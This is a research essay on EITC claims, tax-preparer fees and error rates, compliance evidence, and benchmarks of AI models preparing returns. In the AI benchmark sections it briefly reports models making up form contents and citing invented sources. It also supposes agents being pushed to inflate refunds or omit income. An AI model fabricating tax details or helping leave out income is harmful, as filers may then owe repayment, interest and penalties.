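*Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) measures this second kind of knowledge with tax records from 1996 to 2009. Self-employed people have some freedom in what income they report, and many report almost exactly the lowest amount that brings the largest refund. Its measure of how well a neighborhood understood the EITC is the share of claimants who did this. The share was 7.4% in Chicago and 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota, and it nearly tripled nationally over the period. Audits suggest that most of this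 pattern came from misreported income, so the people who understood the credit best were not always entitled to what they got.

Data on people who moved are strong evidence that local knowledge affects refunds. Those who moved from a middling area to one of the best-informed areas soon began to report the refund-maximizing income more often, and their average EITC rose by about $150. Refunds did not fall for people who moved the other way. An effect of local wages or attitudes should have reversed when they left, but people keep what they have learned.

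The link to tax preparers is much weaker. In areas where the share of claimants using a preparer was 10 percentage points higher, the share reporting the refund-maximizing income was about 1 point higher, a large difference given the national average of 2.4%. The link also held among people who did their own returns. Preparers may teach their clients, who then tell their neighbors. But Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that preparers may open offices where refunds are already large. They did not measure whether eligible people claimed the credit, so their work cannot show that preparers raised take-up.

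People who earned only wages gained less. In the best-informed tenth of areas, their average EITC was $122, or 5.1%, higher than in the least-informed tenth. (The paper's introduction gives the difference as 20%, which does not match its results.) Employers report wages to the IRS, so these workers could raise their refunds only by changing how much they worked.

### Companies that left refunds unclaimed

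*The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) shows that money and professional help were not enough to get companies to claim nearly everything they were owed. Zwick studied corporations that made a loss after paying tax on earlier profits. Such a company could set the loss against those profits and get an immediate refund, or save the loss to reduce tax on future profits.

Take a company that pays tax at 35% and loses $100. If it sets the loss against past profits, it receives $35 now. If it waits and uses the loss two years later, the same $35 is worth

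$35 ÷ 1.07² = $30.60

at an interest rate of 7%. If it never makes another profit, it gets nothing. Applying for the refund took a special form and extra work, which Zwick estimates cost most small and medium-sized companies between $40 and $3,000. The median refund available was about $5,700.

Between 1998 and 2011, companies claimed the refund in only 37% of the cases where they were eligible for at least $1,000. They claimed $187 billion of the $357 billion available. The claim rate was 31% among the smallest tenth of companies and 52% among the largest thousandth. By comparison, around 80% of eligible workers claim the EITC. The two rates are not fully comparable, because a company that doesn't claim the refund can still use its loss later, but many of the companies that did not claim gave up more than 30% of the refund's value.

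Nearly all the companies had help with their tax returns. Even among the smallest tenth, outside preparers handled 93% of returns. But preparers differed in how often they claimed the refund. Zwick followed 62,431 companies that changed preparers and compared each company before and after the change. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund for a client than preparers with no professional license. Preparers whose other clients were large also claimed it more often.

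A company might hire a better accountant because it has just hired a better finance manager, who would have claimed the refund anyway. Zwick therefore looked separately at companies whose preparer had died or moved away, and found similar effects. The preparer made no difference for the very largest companies. Some did not claim the refund because they expected an audit to cost more than it was worth, and others because it would have interfered with other tax provisions.

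Low-income workers who pay for tax help mostly get the kind of preparer who did worst in Zwick's comparison. Non-credentialed preparers completed about 82% of the paid-for returns that claimed the EITC for tax year 2022, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Increase Awareness of the Need for IRS Oversight*. In Zwick's study, 83% of the companies that changed preparers used certified public accountants. Zwick's result concerns a difficult corporate refund, and a license may matter less for a routine EITC claim. Still, a count of people with "professional help" would group a cashier with a manufacturer, though they get very different services.

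### Fees, loans and extras

People who claimed the EITC paid part of it to tax preparers. A 2002 study by the Brookings Institution and the Progressive Policy Institute estimated that preparation and related services cost EITC recipients $1.75 billion. In Washington, D.C., they paid preparers an average of 10% of their tax credit refund. Allen-Kyle gives the typical charge in that study as about $114, and reports that by 2016 low-income taxpayers in Washington and Baltimore were paying as much as 22% of the average EITC refund, or around $400. After adjusting for inflation, the $400 charge is about 2.6 times the $114 charge. The two studies did not cover the same places, so fees may not have risen that much nationally.

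Refund loans took a further share of the money. By one estimate that Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches cite, almost half of all EITC dollars for 1999 went to people who had taken out such a loan. Loans and similar products brought in 29.8% of revenue at Jackson Hewitt, the second-largest chain. Chains now advertise interest-free loans, but customers must have the company prepare their return, and Allen-Kyle argues that the preparation fee covers the cost of the loan. Other loans charge over 33% interest.

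Many customers instead buy a refund anticipation check, which Allen-Kyle wrongly describes as an advance. The customer gets no money early. A bank opens a temporary account to receive the refund, takes out the preparer's fee and passes on the rest. This is in effect a short loan of the fee, which is useful to someone who cannot pay a few hundred dollars up front. In 2015, 19 million taxpayers, including more than 10 million EITC claimants, bought one. They paid about $475 million in total, or about $25 each on average, although some paid as much as $60 for the federal refund and $10 more for a state one.

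Customers often do not know the price until the end. Steven H., a former H&R Block preparer, told Allen-Kyle that he regularly prepared returns costing $200 to $500 before extras, and that customers learned the price only after he had entered all their information. By then many were tired and just paid. A lawsuit by the District of Columbia's attorney general alleged a similar problem at Liberty Tax, another chain. According to the suit, the company offered people $50 in cash to file there, then charged EITC claimants who took the offer an average of $93 more, leaving them $43 worse off on average.

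Software companies can sell in the same way. A user who first sees the price after two hours of typing would have to re-enter everything to switch to a cheaper program, so the company can charge more than it could have at the start. One customer in Allen-Kyle's report complained of hidden costs at both TurboTax and H&R Block, but gave no amount for TurboTax. Color Of Change, which campaigns for regulation of preparers, collected these stories from its own email list, so they are better evidence of how the selling works than of how common it is.

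### What one family kept

In the 2016 figures for Washington and Baltimore, $400 was 22% of the average EITC refund, which implies an average of about $1,820. Suppose a family receives this amount, pays the $400 and buys a refund anticipation check at the average price.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $1,820 |
| Preparation fee | −$400 |
| Refund anticipation check | −$25 |
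| **Kept by the family** | **$1,395** |

The family keeps 77% of the credit, and the preparer and the bank share the other $425. That would be a smaller share of the refund if the family also got back tax withheld from its wages. If the IRS later rejected the claim, the family would have to repay all $1,820, including the $425 it never received.

Whether the family gained from paying for help depends on what it would have done otherwise. A new entrant, who would not have filed, is $1,395 better off. A family that would have gone to a volunteer site and received the same credit for nothing is $425 worse off. If a share *p* of a preparer's customers are new entrants and all the others could have filed for free, the average customer's gain is

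*p* × $1,395 − (1 − *p*) × $425 = *p* × $1,820 − $425

which is positive when *p* is more than about 23%. So the business could take nearly a quarter of every credit and its customers would still be better off on average, provided that at least one in four would otherwise have missed out. But the other three would be paying for something they could have had for free.

Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches's estimate of 79% is far above that line, but it applies only to the additional people who filed electronically when a state started its program. Most of a chain's customers in any year have filed before. With EITC take-up at around 80% and most claimants already using a preparer, new entrants probably make up well under a quarter of customers in an ordinary year. If so, paid preparers did the most good while they were expanding, and have since charged many of the same families every spring for a credit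 the families would have claimed anyway. But some of those families could not easily reach a free site, and paying saves some of them time or worry.

### Where preparers set up shop

Tax preparers cluster where people claim the EITC. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches report that in the largest metropolitan areas in 1999, zip codes where more than 30% of taxpayers claimed the credit had 15 businesses authorized to file electronically per 10,000 taxpayers, compared with 10 in zip codes where fewer than 5% did. Weinstein and Patten (*The Price of Paying Taxes II*, 2016) found about 75% more of these businesses per filer in zip codes with the most EITC claimants than in those with a moderate number. Allen-Kyle found that counties with more Black taxpayers and EITC claimants had 14% more Jackson Hewitt offices and 7% more Liberty Tax offices, after adjusting for population.

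These are all correlations. A nearby office might persuade people to claim, or a chain might open where people already claim. Jackson Hewitt's founder planned the company's expansion around the places where the IRS was testing electronic filing, so at least one chain went where it could sell quick refunds. The state programs are better evidence that preparers also led people to claim, because state governments set the programs' dates.

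A business that takes its fee out of refunds will look first for people with large ones. In the 1990s these were working parents in the income range where the EITC was highest. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches found an increase in claims in this group but none among people with incomes below about $10,600, although the 1994 change in eligibility makes the second result less reliable. The non-filers in the IRS letter experiment would not have been attractive customers either, because a $400 fee would take 46% of an $861 credit.

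## How often human preparers, software and AI get it wrong

A family can rely on its tax refund only if its return was correct. In 2006 and 2014, government investigators posed as customers at 38 tax preparation offices, and 34 of the offices calculated the wrong refund. In 2025, AI models completed no more than about a third of simple returns correctly. By late 2026, the best models got the final result right in about four out of five harder cases. The tests differ in almost every respect, so these results don't show that AI is now several times as accurate as a preparer.

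### What counts as an error

A tax return contains an error if it differs from the return the law requires for that taxpayer. Some errors, such as a wrong name or figure on a line, leave the refund unchanged. Others make the refund too small, which costs the taxpayer money, or too large, in which case the taxpayer may have to repay the excess.

One tax return can contain some errors that lower the refund and others that raise it. In 2014, five preparers gave a fictional mechanic created by GAO a smaller sales tax deduction than he could have claimed. At least four of the five still calculated too large a refund, because they made bigger mistakes elsewhere on the return.

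The error rate also depends on whether one counts wrong lines or wrong returns. A return with one wrong line out of 20 has 95% of its lines correct, but the whole return still counts as wrong.

### Undercover visits to preparers

In early 2006, GAO staff visited 19 outlets of several tax preparation chains in a large metropolitan area. Some posed as a plumber with a child in college, side work and enough deductions to itemize. Others posed as a single mother who worked in a shop and also earned money babysitting. One of her two children lived with her and the other with a grandmother.

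In 2014 GAO visited 19 randomly selected chain offices, again in a single metropolitan area. The customers this time were a waitress with cash tips, one child at home and another living elsewhere, and a mechanic who had side income, as did his wife.

| Customer | Returns | Correct refund | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber, 2006 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Shop worker, 2006 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
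| Waitress, 2014 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Mechanic, 2014 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The 2014 refunds ranged from $52 too small to $3,718 too large. Four of the 17 wrong refunds were off by $52 or less, which few customers would care about, but the other 13 were at least $100 too large.

Most of the large errors in 2014 came from leaving out cash income or claiming the EITC for a child who lived elsewhere. Four preparers left out the waitress's unreported tips, which made her refund $654 too large. Three more left out the tips and also claimed the EITC for both children, calculating a refund of $7,522 when she was due $3,804. Four preparers left out the mechanic's side income, which made his refund between $2,677 and $3,281 too large, partly because his income then appeared low enough to qualify for the EITC.

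Some of these preparers did not know the rules. One asked the waitress about her older child and learned that the child stayed with her only on weekends. After consulting the office manager, the preparer wrongly told her that she could claim the child if nobody else did. In 2006, three preparers took down the names and birth dates of the shop worker's children but never asked where they lived. Two others gave her a worksheet, then claimed both children even though she had written that one did not live with her. In 2014, two preparers showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income, then left the income out, which looks more like deliberate overclaiming than a mistake.

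The plumber was the customer most likely to lose money. Five preparers understated his refund by a total of $3,465, and two of them made errors of over $1,500 each. Two preparers gave him the standard deduction although his itemized deductions were worth about $4,000 more. Three missed the education credit that would have saved him the most.

Over the two investigations, 28 of the 34 wrong refunds were too large. That share depends on the mix of invented customers, so it doesn't show that preparers' mistakes generally favor their clients. Three of the four customers had cash or side income and either a child who lived elsewhere or a credit that depended on low income, all of which make it easy to claim too much. The plumber had more deductions for a preparer to miss, and got a refund that was too small more often than one that was too large.

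GAO warned that its results do not generalize to all preparers. It visited only chain offices, and few enough that chance could have affected the results considerably. Even if the 2014 offices had been a random sample of the whole industry, 2 correct refunds out of 19 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 33%. The congressional tax staff who helped work out the correct answers in 2006 also cautioned that a preparer might reasonably reach a different conclusion on some points.

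The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, tested the small businesses that GAO had left out and published its results in March 2026. Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* describes 53 visits to non-credentialed preparers in six states during the 2025 filing season. The testers came from nonprofits and from clinics that represent low-income taxpayers, and only one went to a chain.

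They used three scenarios:

- **Unmarried parents living with their two children.** Preparers got the filing status, the Child Tax Credit and the refund wrong. According to Leddy, in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers*, 9 of the 11 returns were incorrect.
- **Two adults and a young child.** Every preparer who completed a return treated the child as a "qualifying child" when the law made the child a "qualifying relative", a category with different credits. Every refund was wrong.
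- **A person with a job and a business run from home.** Every return misreported the business income. Some preparers left out cash, and some estimated or made up deductions, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows*.

Leddy reports that the 53 visits produced only 25 returns, so at most two of the 25 were right. Preparers who turned a tester away usually did so because the tester had no Social Security card for a child. Those preparers may have been more careful than the rest, in which case the 25 returns make preparers as a whole look worse than they are. But a parent who is turned away doesn't get any help either.

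The Center campaigns for regulation of preparers, and it chose issues on which audits or mistakes are common. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) reported a similar result from earlier visits in Florida and North Carolina, with problems in 27 of 29 tests, though a "problem" there could be something other than a wrong refund. All these visits are good evidence that serious mistakes are easy to find on returns with cash income or complicated families, but they do not show how often an ordinary customer gets a wrong return.

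### What audits of ordinary returns show

Audits of real returns are a better guide to how common errors are. The IRS audits a sample of returns in its National Research Program to measure how well people comply with the tax law. Using the results for tax years 2006 to 2009, GAO estimated that 60% of returns by paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax or the refund, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves. The median additional tax owed was $354 with a preparer and $169 without one, much less than the largest errors in the undercover visits.

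It would be easy to read this as evidence that preparers are worse than their clients. But people hire preparers more often for complicated returns, which offer more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose that 40% of simple returns and 70% of complicated ones contain an error, no matter who prepares them. Suppose also that two-thirds of preparers' returns are complicated, but only one-third of self-prepared ones. The error rates are then

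preparers: ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 70% = 60%

self-prepared: ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 70% = 50%

These are exactly GAO's figures, although preparers in the example are just as accurate as everyone else.

The example assumes a slightly stronger link between complicated returns and the use of preparers than the data show. Since preparers completed about 56% of all returns, the example implies that they did 72% of the complicated ones and 39% of the simple ones. In tax year 2011, they did 63% of returns on the full Form 1040 and 41% of those on the 1040EZ, the simplest form. Form choice is only a rough measure of complexity, but these figures suggest that differences between clients could explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

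Clients also cause some of the errors on preparers' returns. If a waitress never mentions her tips, even an excellent accountant will understate her income.

The gap was smaller or absent on some lines. Preparers' returns had an error in the EITC 51% of the time, compared with 44% for self-prepared returns. Education credits and student loan interest showed no statistically significant difference. People who pay preparers may still differ from those who file themselves, since a parent with a complicated custody arrangement has more reason to pay for help with the EITC.

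GAO's 60% combines accountants with people who have no qualification at all. The Center for Taxpayer Rights found that non-credentialed preparers' returns accounted for over 94% of the dollars by which the IRS adjusted EITC claims for tax year 2021, as the Journal of Accountancy reports. Non-credentialed preparers did about 82% of paid-for EITC returns the following year. If both figures compare paid preparers only, the adjustments per return were about

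(94 ÷ 82) ÷ (6 ÷ 18) = 3.4

times as large for non-credentialed preparers as for the others. The IRS does not choose most of its audits at random, so part of this difference may reflect where it looks.

### Software and official help

Tax software makes few arithmetic mistakes, but it can't check whether the user has entered the right facts. In 2008, the Treasury's inspector general tested preparers on simple cases that did not depend on interpretation. The preparers all used commercial software and still made significant errors, according to The Tax Adviser. In the Center for Taxpayer Rights' visits, too, the problems were mostly questions that preparers failed to ask or rules that they misunderstood, and software will accept the wrong entries that result.

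People who use software at home probably make similar mistakes. The IRS audits group them with people who used pencil and paper, so the 50% estimate is not an error rate for software alone. But the share of taxpayers filing without software or a preparer was already falling quickly in those years, so pencil-and-paper filers are unlikely to account for most of the errors.

GAO and the Center for Taxpayer Rights did not use their invented customers to test volunteer sites. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026) provides newer evidence on another free service, the IRS's walk-in offices. It describes 91 unannounced visits during the 2025 filing season. The visitors got full assistance in 61 of them, and the answer was wrong in 28 of those 61, or 46%.

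Each visitor asked one of three questions. Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were about a newly married person whose spouse's old tax debts might use up their joint refund. The other eight were about either selling a home or claiming a credit for a child's college costs. TIGTA did not choose the offices at random, and a different mix of questions could easily have changed the result.

IRS staff are supposed to answer such questions with an internal program that asks about the taxpayer's circumstances and then generates the answer. TIGTA used that program's answers as its standard of correctness, and saw that employees did not always use it. Managers explained that some staff had tried to answer from memory questions that went beyond their training. (In 19 further visits, staff gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief exchange, usually at the door, and in 11 others a guard turned the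 visitor away or the office was closed.)

This is encouraging for software that asks the right questions in order. It also suggests that an AI agent might help people who don't know which program to open or which question to ask. They could describe their situation in ordinary words and let the agent run the fixed rules.

### AI models on tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could calculate a tax return once they had all the facts. The researchers work for Column Tax, which makes a conventional tax engine, the part of tax software that calculates the return. They used 51 invented taxpayers from the company's test cases, all with fairly simple federal returns for 2024. The model received each taxpayer's wages, family details and other information in an organized file, and had to fill in the main lines of Form 1040. A return counted as correct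 only if every line the researchers checked matched the engine's answer to the dollar.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right, or 52% if each line could be off by up to $5. It got 81% of individual lines right. At that rate, it would complete fewer than 2% of 20-line returns without a mistake if its mistakes were independent. But they tended to cluster, with one early mistake often spoiling many later lines, while other returns had none.

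Many of the small errors arose because the models applied the tax rates directly instead of looking up the tax in a table, as the instructions require for taxable income under $100,000. The table gives the same amount for everyone within a $50 band. For a single parent with taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789, when the table gives $2,792. The IRS requires the exact figure, but a $3 difference would hardly matter to the taxpayer.

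Other errors were more serious. Models misjudged who qualified for the Child Tax Credit and the EITC. Gemini 2.5 Flash made up the contents of some lines on a form for health insurance credits and used the wrong poverty threshold. The same model could also get a return right on one attempt and wrong on the next, which would be unusual for conventional software.

The conventional engine scored 100% in this test by definition, because the researchers used it to check the answers. Column Tax also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI needs such an engine, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

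Newer models have done much better on a more demanding test. *TaxLab* (formerly TaxBench), a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, contains 55 invented taxpayers with returns for 2025. An AI agent receives IRS guidance, an empty workbook for the return and only part of the taxpayer's information. It has to notice that something is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. The simulated taxpayer answers only the question asked, so an agent that never asks where the children live will not find out.

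To produce the correct answers, the researchers wrote 3,142 rules that connect entries on tax forms with official sources, and had an accountant check each one. They score the agents in three ways:

| Measure | What must be right | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Final return accuracy | The final result on Form 1040 | 81.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Compliance field accuracy | Each entry that an accountant marked as important, counted separately | 91.9% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
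| Perfect filing accuracy | All the important entries on the same return | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

So the best agent got at least one important entry wrong on more than a third of returns. The strongest models' errors were concentrated in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, made mistakes on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. A company could address this by sending those parts of a return to a person or conventional software.

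The change from 32% in July 2025 to 64% on this test doesn't measure progress, because the two tests differ. TaxLab is harder in that agents have to ask for facts and the cases together cover 63 tax issues, but it also gives agents tools and documents that the earlier models lacked. Access to IRS documents alone raised the perfect filing score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 7.3 percentage points. It is still safe to say that the models have improved a lot, since the 2025 ones failed most returns even when given all the facts.

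TaxLab leaves out some of what makes real returns difficult. Its simulated taxpayer answers from a fixed set of facts, whereas a real father may misremember how many nights his daughter slept at his home. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using AI often left out important information. TaxLab improves on tests that supply every fact because it checks whether an agent asks for what is missing, but it can't show whether an anxious or confused person would give a useful answer.

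### AI on corporate tax questions

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), updated in September, tests AI agents on tax research for companies. The agent gets a question, searches for laws and guidance, and submits an answer with its sources. Tax professionals wrote the 193 questions and, for each one, a list of points the answer must contain, about 24 on average. Another AI model grades the answers.

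Each point has a weight, and about 40% of them are essential. If the answer lacks even one essential point, its score is zero. Otherwise the score is

share of weighted points earned × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of sources that are real)

An answer that earned 90% of the points but invented half its sources would score 76.5% (0.9 × 0.85). That penalty is mild given how much trouble invented citations have caused people in court.

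Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.6%, but it covered every point on only 49% of questions. Models lost marks more often for omissions than for errors. Calculation was the easiest category for nearly all of them, with a best score of 88%. It had been one of the main weaknesses in 2025, and these agents have a calculator, which probably helps. Preparing forms and working out which rulings apply were the hardest categories.

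Fable 5.1 cost about $13 a question and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 about 32 cents, yet Muse Spark scored 71.9%, less than six points below Fable. The gap was wider for complete answers, which Muse Spark gave 37% of the time. The price difference could affect who gets good help, since a company would hardly notice the extra $13 but a person disputing a $60 charge might.

Checking one AI tool's answer against others can give false confidence, because the tools can make the same mistake. One published question was about how New York and California treat a tax credit that a partnership passes to its partners. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those 12 missed the same essential point.

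Few households need to know about corporate reorganizations, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AI answers an ordinary filer's questions. They are more relevant to whether AI can replace some of the research accountants do for companies.

### The tax agency's own chatbot

The IRS runs a chatbot for people who owe taxes or have not filed. It gives prewritten answers to the topics it recognizes and isn't a language model. In March 2025, TIGTA auditors followed 206 sequences of menu choices and found a response that needed improvement in 29 of them, or 14% (*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026). Some of these responses contained a broken link, and others offered a form without explaining how to complete it.

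The chatbot was much worse when people typed their own words. It either failed to recognize or inadequately answered 44 of 53 search terms. Typing "debit card" brought back the opening menu, and some other searches produced computer code. Spanish speakers could not type a search because the Spanish version had only menus.

These failures resemble those of old telephone menus more than those of ChatGPT, which will attempt almost any question in Spanish or English. People can easily recognize an unhelpful answer, such as a page of computer code, and know to look elsewhere, but they may act on a wrong answer that is fluently written.

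The IRS could not learn this from its users. The chatbot asked people whether its information had helped and said the agency was collecting their feedback, but officials told TIGTA that nobody collected or read the answers. The agency says it has since fixed the broken links and insufficient responses, and has asked its supplier to add a search box in Spanish. The IRS's plans for more advanced AI are on hold indefinitely.

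### Why the scores cannot be compared directly

The preparers GAO tested got 4 of 38 refunds right, while the best AI agent got the final result right on 82% of TaxLab's cases. These results can't be compared directly because the tests measured different things.

Part of the difference comes from the cases. GAO tested nine or ten preparers on each of four taxpayers, so one awkward fact, such as the waitress's tips, could cause many errors. TaxLab has 55 taxpayers with widely varied issues. Preparers might do well on many of those cases, and an AI agent might do badly on the waitress's return.

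The two groups also had different incentives. GAO's visitors in 2006 always mentioned their side income before they left, even if nobody asked, so preparers who ignored it knew about it. Some told the customer that the IRS would never find out. A preparer may want a happy customer who comes back next year, whereas an agent in a benchmark gains nothing from a larger refund. That could change once companies advertise agents by the size of the refunds they get, or once users start asking them to leave things out.

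The studies also score errors differently. GAO's investigation counted a preparer who was $17 off as wrong, while TaxLab's most generous measure would count a model as right if it missed a deduction that didn't affect the final result. Undercover visits also cover the whole experience, including a preparer's refusal to do the return because a Social Security card is missing.

DAPLab and Vals AI do not give scores for ordinary preparers on the same cases. A fair comparison would send the same people, with the same papers, to a preparer, a volunteer site, a software package and an AI agent, check all the returns against one answer, and count the people who give up.

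### How the mistakes differ

| Helper | Typical mistakes | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paid preparer | Omits cash income, claims the wrong child, misses a deduction | Does not ask, does not know the rule, or wants to please the customer |
| Tax software | Produces a correct calculation from wrong facts | The user misunderstands a question or guesses |
| Preprogrammed chatbot | Fails to recognize a question or sends the user elsewhere | Nobody wrote an answer for it |
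| AI chatbot or agent | Applies the wrong rule, omits a condition, makes up a detail | The model does not check its answer against the official source |

AI could reduce the mistakes caused by unasked questions. An agent can ask about each child's living arrangements without being affected by fatigue or a queue of clients. It could also explain to software users what a question means. Conventional software is still safer for calculation, so an agent could collect the facts in conversation and pass them to a tax engine, though the result would still depend on the user telling the truth.

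GAO's visits suggest that the same mistake can spread among human preparers, as it can through an AI model. Four preparers made the same $654 error and three made the same $3,718 error, because they shared wrong beliefs about tips and children. A preparer who is wrong about the EITC might affect a few hundred clients, while a popular AI model that makes the same mistake could affect millions. If somebody noticed the mistake, the AI company could also correct it for all of them in one update.

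### Who pays for a mistake

Because taxpayers are responsible for their own returns, a preparer's mistake can be expensive for the client. If GAO's waitress with the $7,522 refund had really filed her return and the IRS had later found the errors, she would have had to repay $3,718 with interest. The 20% penalty for negligence could have added about $744. She would also have paid the preparer a fee, which for her return ranged from $160 to $408 across the ten offices.

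The IRS can also penalize preparers, but the money goes to the government, not the client. By January 2025 it had charged non-credentialed preparers $66.5 million in penalties and collected about $12.5 million, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Clients who want compensation have to pursue the preparer themselves. If they used a free chatbot, there may be no preparer for the IRS to penalize.

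Official advice may not protect her either. TIGTA warns that people who act on a wrong answer from a walk-in office may receive a demand for underpaid tax, get a smaller refund than they were due, or face an audit.

If the refund is too small, the taxpayer loses money, usually without knowing. The IRS has little reason to tell GAO's plumber that he could have deducted another $4,000. So complaints and audits tend to reveal errors in the taxpayer's favor, and a tool that makes its users overpay could keep a good reputation for years.

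### Who can notice a mistake

The people who most need help are often the least able to check it. An accountant using an AI agent can spot an odd deduction, but a cashier filing for the first time may notice only the refund. A large refund is also unlikely to alert customers to a mistake, because most of them hope for one.

This matters for who gains first. Suppose that an AI tool makes a costly error on 20% of returns. An experienced user notices three-quarters of them, and a new filer notices one in ten. The errors that remain are

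experienced user: 20% × (1 − 0.75) = 5%

new filer: 20% × (1 − 0.10) = 18%

Both people use the same tool, but the new filer is more than three times as likely to send in a wrong return. If the tool's error rate fell to 2%, the new filer would send in a wrong return 1.8% of the time and the other person 0.5% of the time. The ratio would stay the same, but the difference would shrink from 13 percentage points to 1.3. A more accurate tool therefore helps the new filer more, even if she never learns to check its work.

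Low-income workers already face this problem with non-credentialed preparers, and they are also less able to afford a mistake. A household earning $200,000 a year could repay $3,718 with little trouble, but it could take the waitress years.

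## Whether help makes people follow the tax rules

A helper who knows the tax rules can show a client how to follow them or how to stretch them, and paid preparers in the United States have done both. Random audits suggest that using a paid preparer raises unreported income by about $3,900 per return, but little or none of that is wages. AI's effect on compliance may therefore depend mostly on where a person's income comes from and who profits from a bigger refund.

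### Compliance, accuracy, avoidance and evasion

Compliance means reporting what the law requires, and accuracy is a stricter standard. A taxpayer who forgets a deduction has complied, because claiming it is optional, but her return is inaccurate and she pays too much. Avoidance means reducing tax lawfully, while evasion means deliberately reporting less than the law requires. Someone who underpays through an honest mistake has failed to comply but has not evaded tax.

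A self-employed designer who works at home can deduct the cost of a room that she uses regularly and exclusively for her business, and doing so is avoidance. If she knows the rule but claims the dining room where her family eats every night, that is evasion. If she uses a spare room only for work but its closet holds the family's suitcases, an IRS auditor might reject the deduction, while an accountant might argue that the closet is not part of the office. Compliance studies usually treat the auditor's view as correct, so they count some arguable claims as violations.

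### Clear rules and unclear rules

The best-known finding about tax preparers and compliance is that they seem to enforce clear rules, which improves compliance, and exploit ambiguous ones, which reduces it. This finding is associated with *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (Klepper, Mazur and Nagin, 1991). Research on this question used IRS audits to compare paid and self-prepared returns line by line, and measured how unclear the law was on each line with an index based on the IRS's published rulings.

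Preparers have reasons to behave this way. Clients want larger refunds and may go elsewhere if they don't get them. But a preparer who breaks clear rules risks penalties and a bad reputation with the IRS. When the IRS investigates a preparer, it typically audits about 30 of the preparer's clients, according to Masken's *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests*. The paper reproduces IRS letters that listed penalties of at least $1,000 per return for an unreasonable position and at least $5,000 for reckless or intentional disregard of the rules.

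Suppose that a doubtful deduction makes a client worth $30 more to the preparer, through a higher fee or repeat business, and that the IRS would examine 2% of such returns. If the deduction plainly breaks a rule and the preparer knows it, the expected penalty is

0.02 × $5,000 = $100

and the preparer should refuse. If the rule is unclear and the deduction has a reasonable legal basis, there is no penalty, and the preparer gains $30 by claiming it.

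The same calculation helps explain why GAO's undercover customers met so many preparers who ignored clear rules. The IRS has collected only about 19% of the penalties it has charged non-credentialed preparers. At that rate, the expected penalty in the example falls to $19, which makes even a clear violation profitable.

### Who reports less with a preparer

Erard (1993), in *Taxation with Representation*, used IRS audit data to model the choice of preparer and the amount of noncompliance together. People who used tax practitioners complied less, especially if the practitioner was a certified public accountant or a lawyer. These are the best-qualified preparers, but they also know the most about unclear rules, which may explain the result.

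The largest US study since then, *Seeking Professional Help* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2024), used about 135,000 random audits from 2006 to 2014. An earlier version, *Seeking Professional Advice* (2020), shows how the researchers allowed for preparers getting the more complicated returns. They predicted whether each person would use a preparer from the share of people in the same zip code who did, then compared audit results according to that prediction. A simple comparison had found $1,284 more unreported taxable income per return when a preparer was used. The new method raised that estimate to $3,340, and the published paper's estimate for income is roughly $3,900.

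The method works only if neighbors' use of preparers affects a person's honesty solely by making that person more likely to hire one. That may not be true, because Chetty and colleagues' work suggests that tax tricks spread between neighbors. If they do, the $3,900 includes some of that effect, and preparers may be less to blame.

The 2020 version also breaks the effect down by income. The table shows how much more the auditors added to the returns of people who used a paid preparer.

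| Income | Added to taxable income | Added to tax |
|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | $399 (not statistically significant) | $159 (not statistically significant) |
| $15,000 to $35,000 | $2,413 | $515 |
| $35,000 to $70,000 | $5,400 | $1,194 |
| $70,000 to $150,000 | $8,902 | $2,259 |
| Over $150,000 | $19,341 | $5,717 |

The audits were random, and the IRS audits few people in an ordinary year, so most taxpayers in the bottom row would otherwise have kept the $5,717. Other taxpayers would have had to make up the difference.

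DeBacker and colleagues, like Erard, found larger effects for lawyers ($5,912 of taxable income) and certified public accountants ($2,348) than for preparers without a major credential ($931). This is compatible with the evidence that non-credentialed preparers make most of the costly errors on EITC claims, because lawyers typically serve people with a business and several kinds of income, while storefront preparers typically serve parents who earn wages.

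In the published study, however, low-income people who had volunteers prepare their returns complied about as well as people who prepared their own. This may be because volunteers earn nothing from a larger refund, though their clients also have fewer chances to hide income.

Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization*, measured all tax reduction, lawful or not, in US returns from 2011 to 2020. They tracked whether people's taxes changed when they switched preparers. Preparers who were one standard deviation better at reducing taxes lowered their clients' tax by an average of 0.5% of income, and by over 0.6% at the top of the income distribution. After fees, the average saving ranged from nearly $50 for the poorest clients to almost $8,000 for the richest 1%. The fee data come only from people who itemized deductions, so the lower figure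 may not apply to typical low-income clients. The researchers estimate that the government would collect $54.4 billion more if paid preparers did not exist.

The preparers who saved their clients the most also had more clients picked for audit, so some of their skill may be in helping clients evade tax. But Avivi and colleagues point out that people who want to evade tax may seek out such preparers.

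### Italian accountants and news of audits

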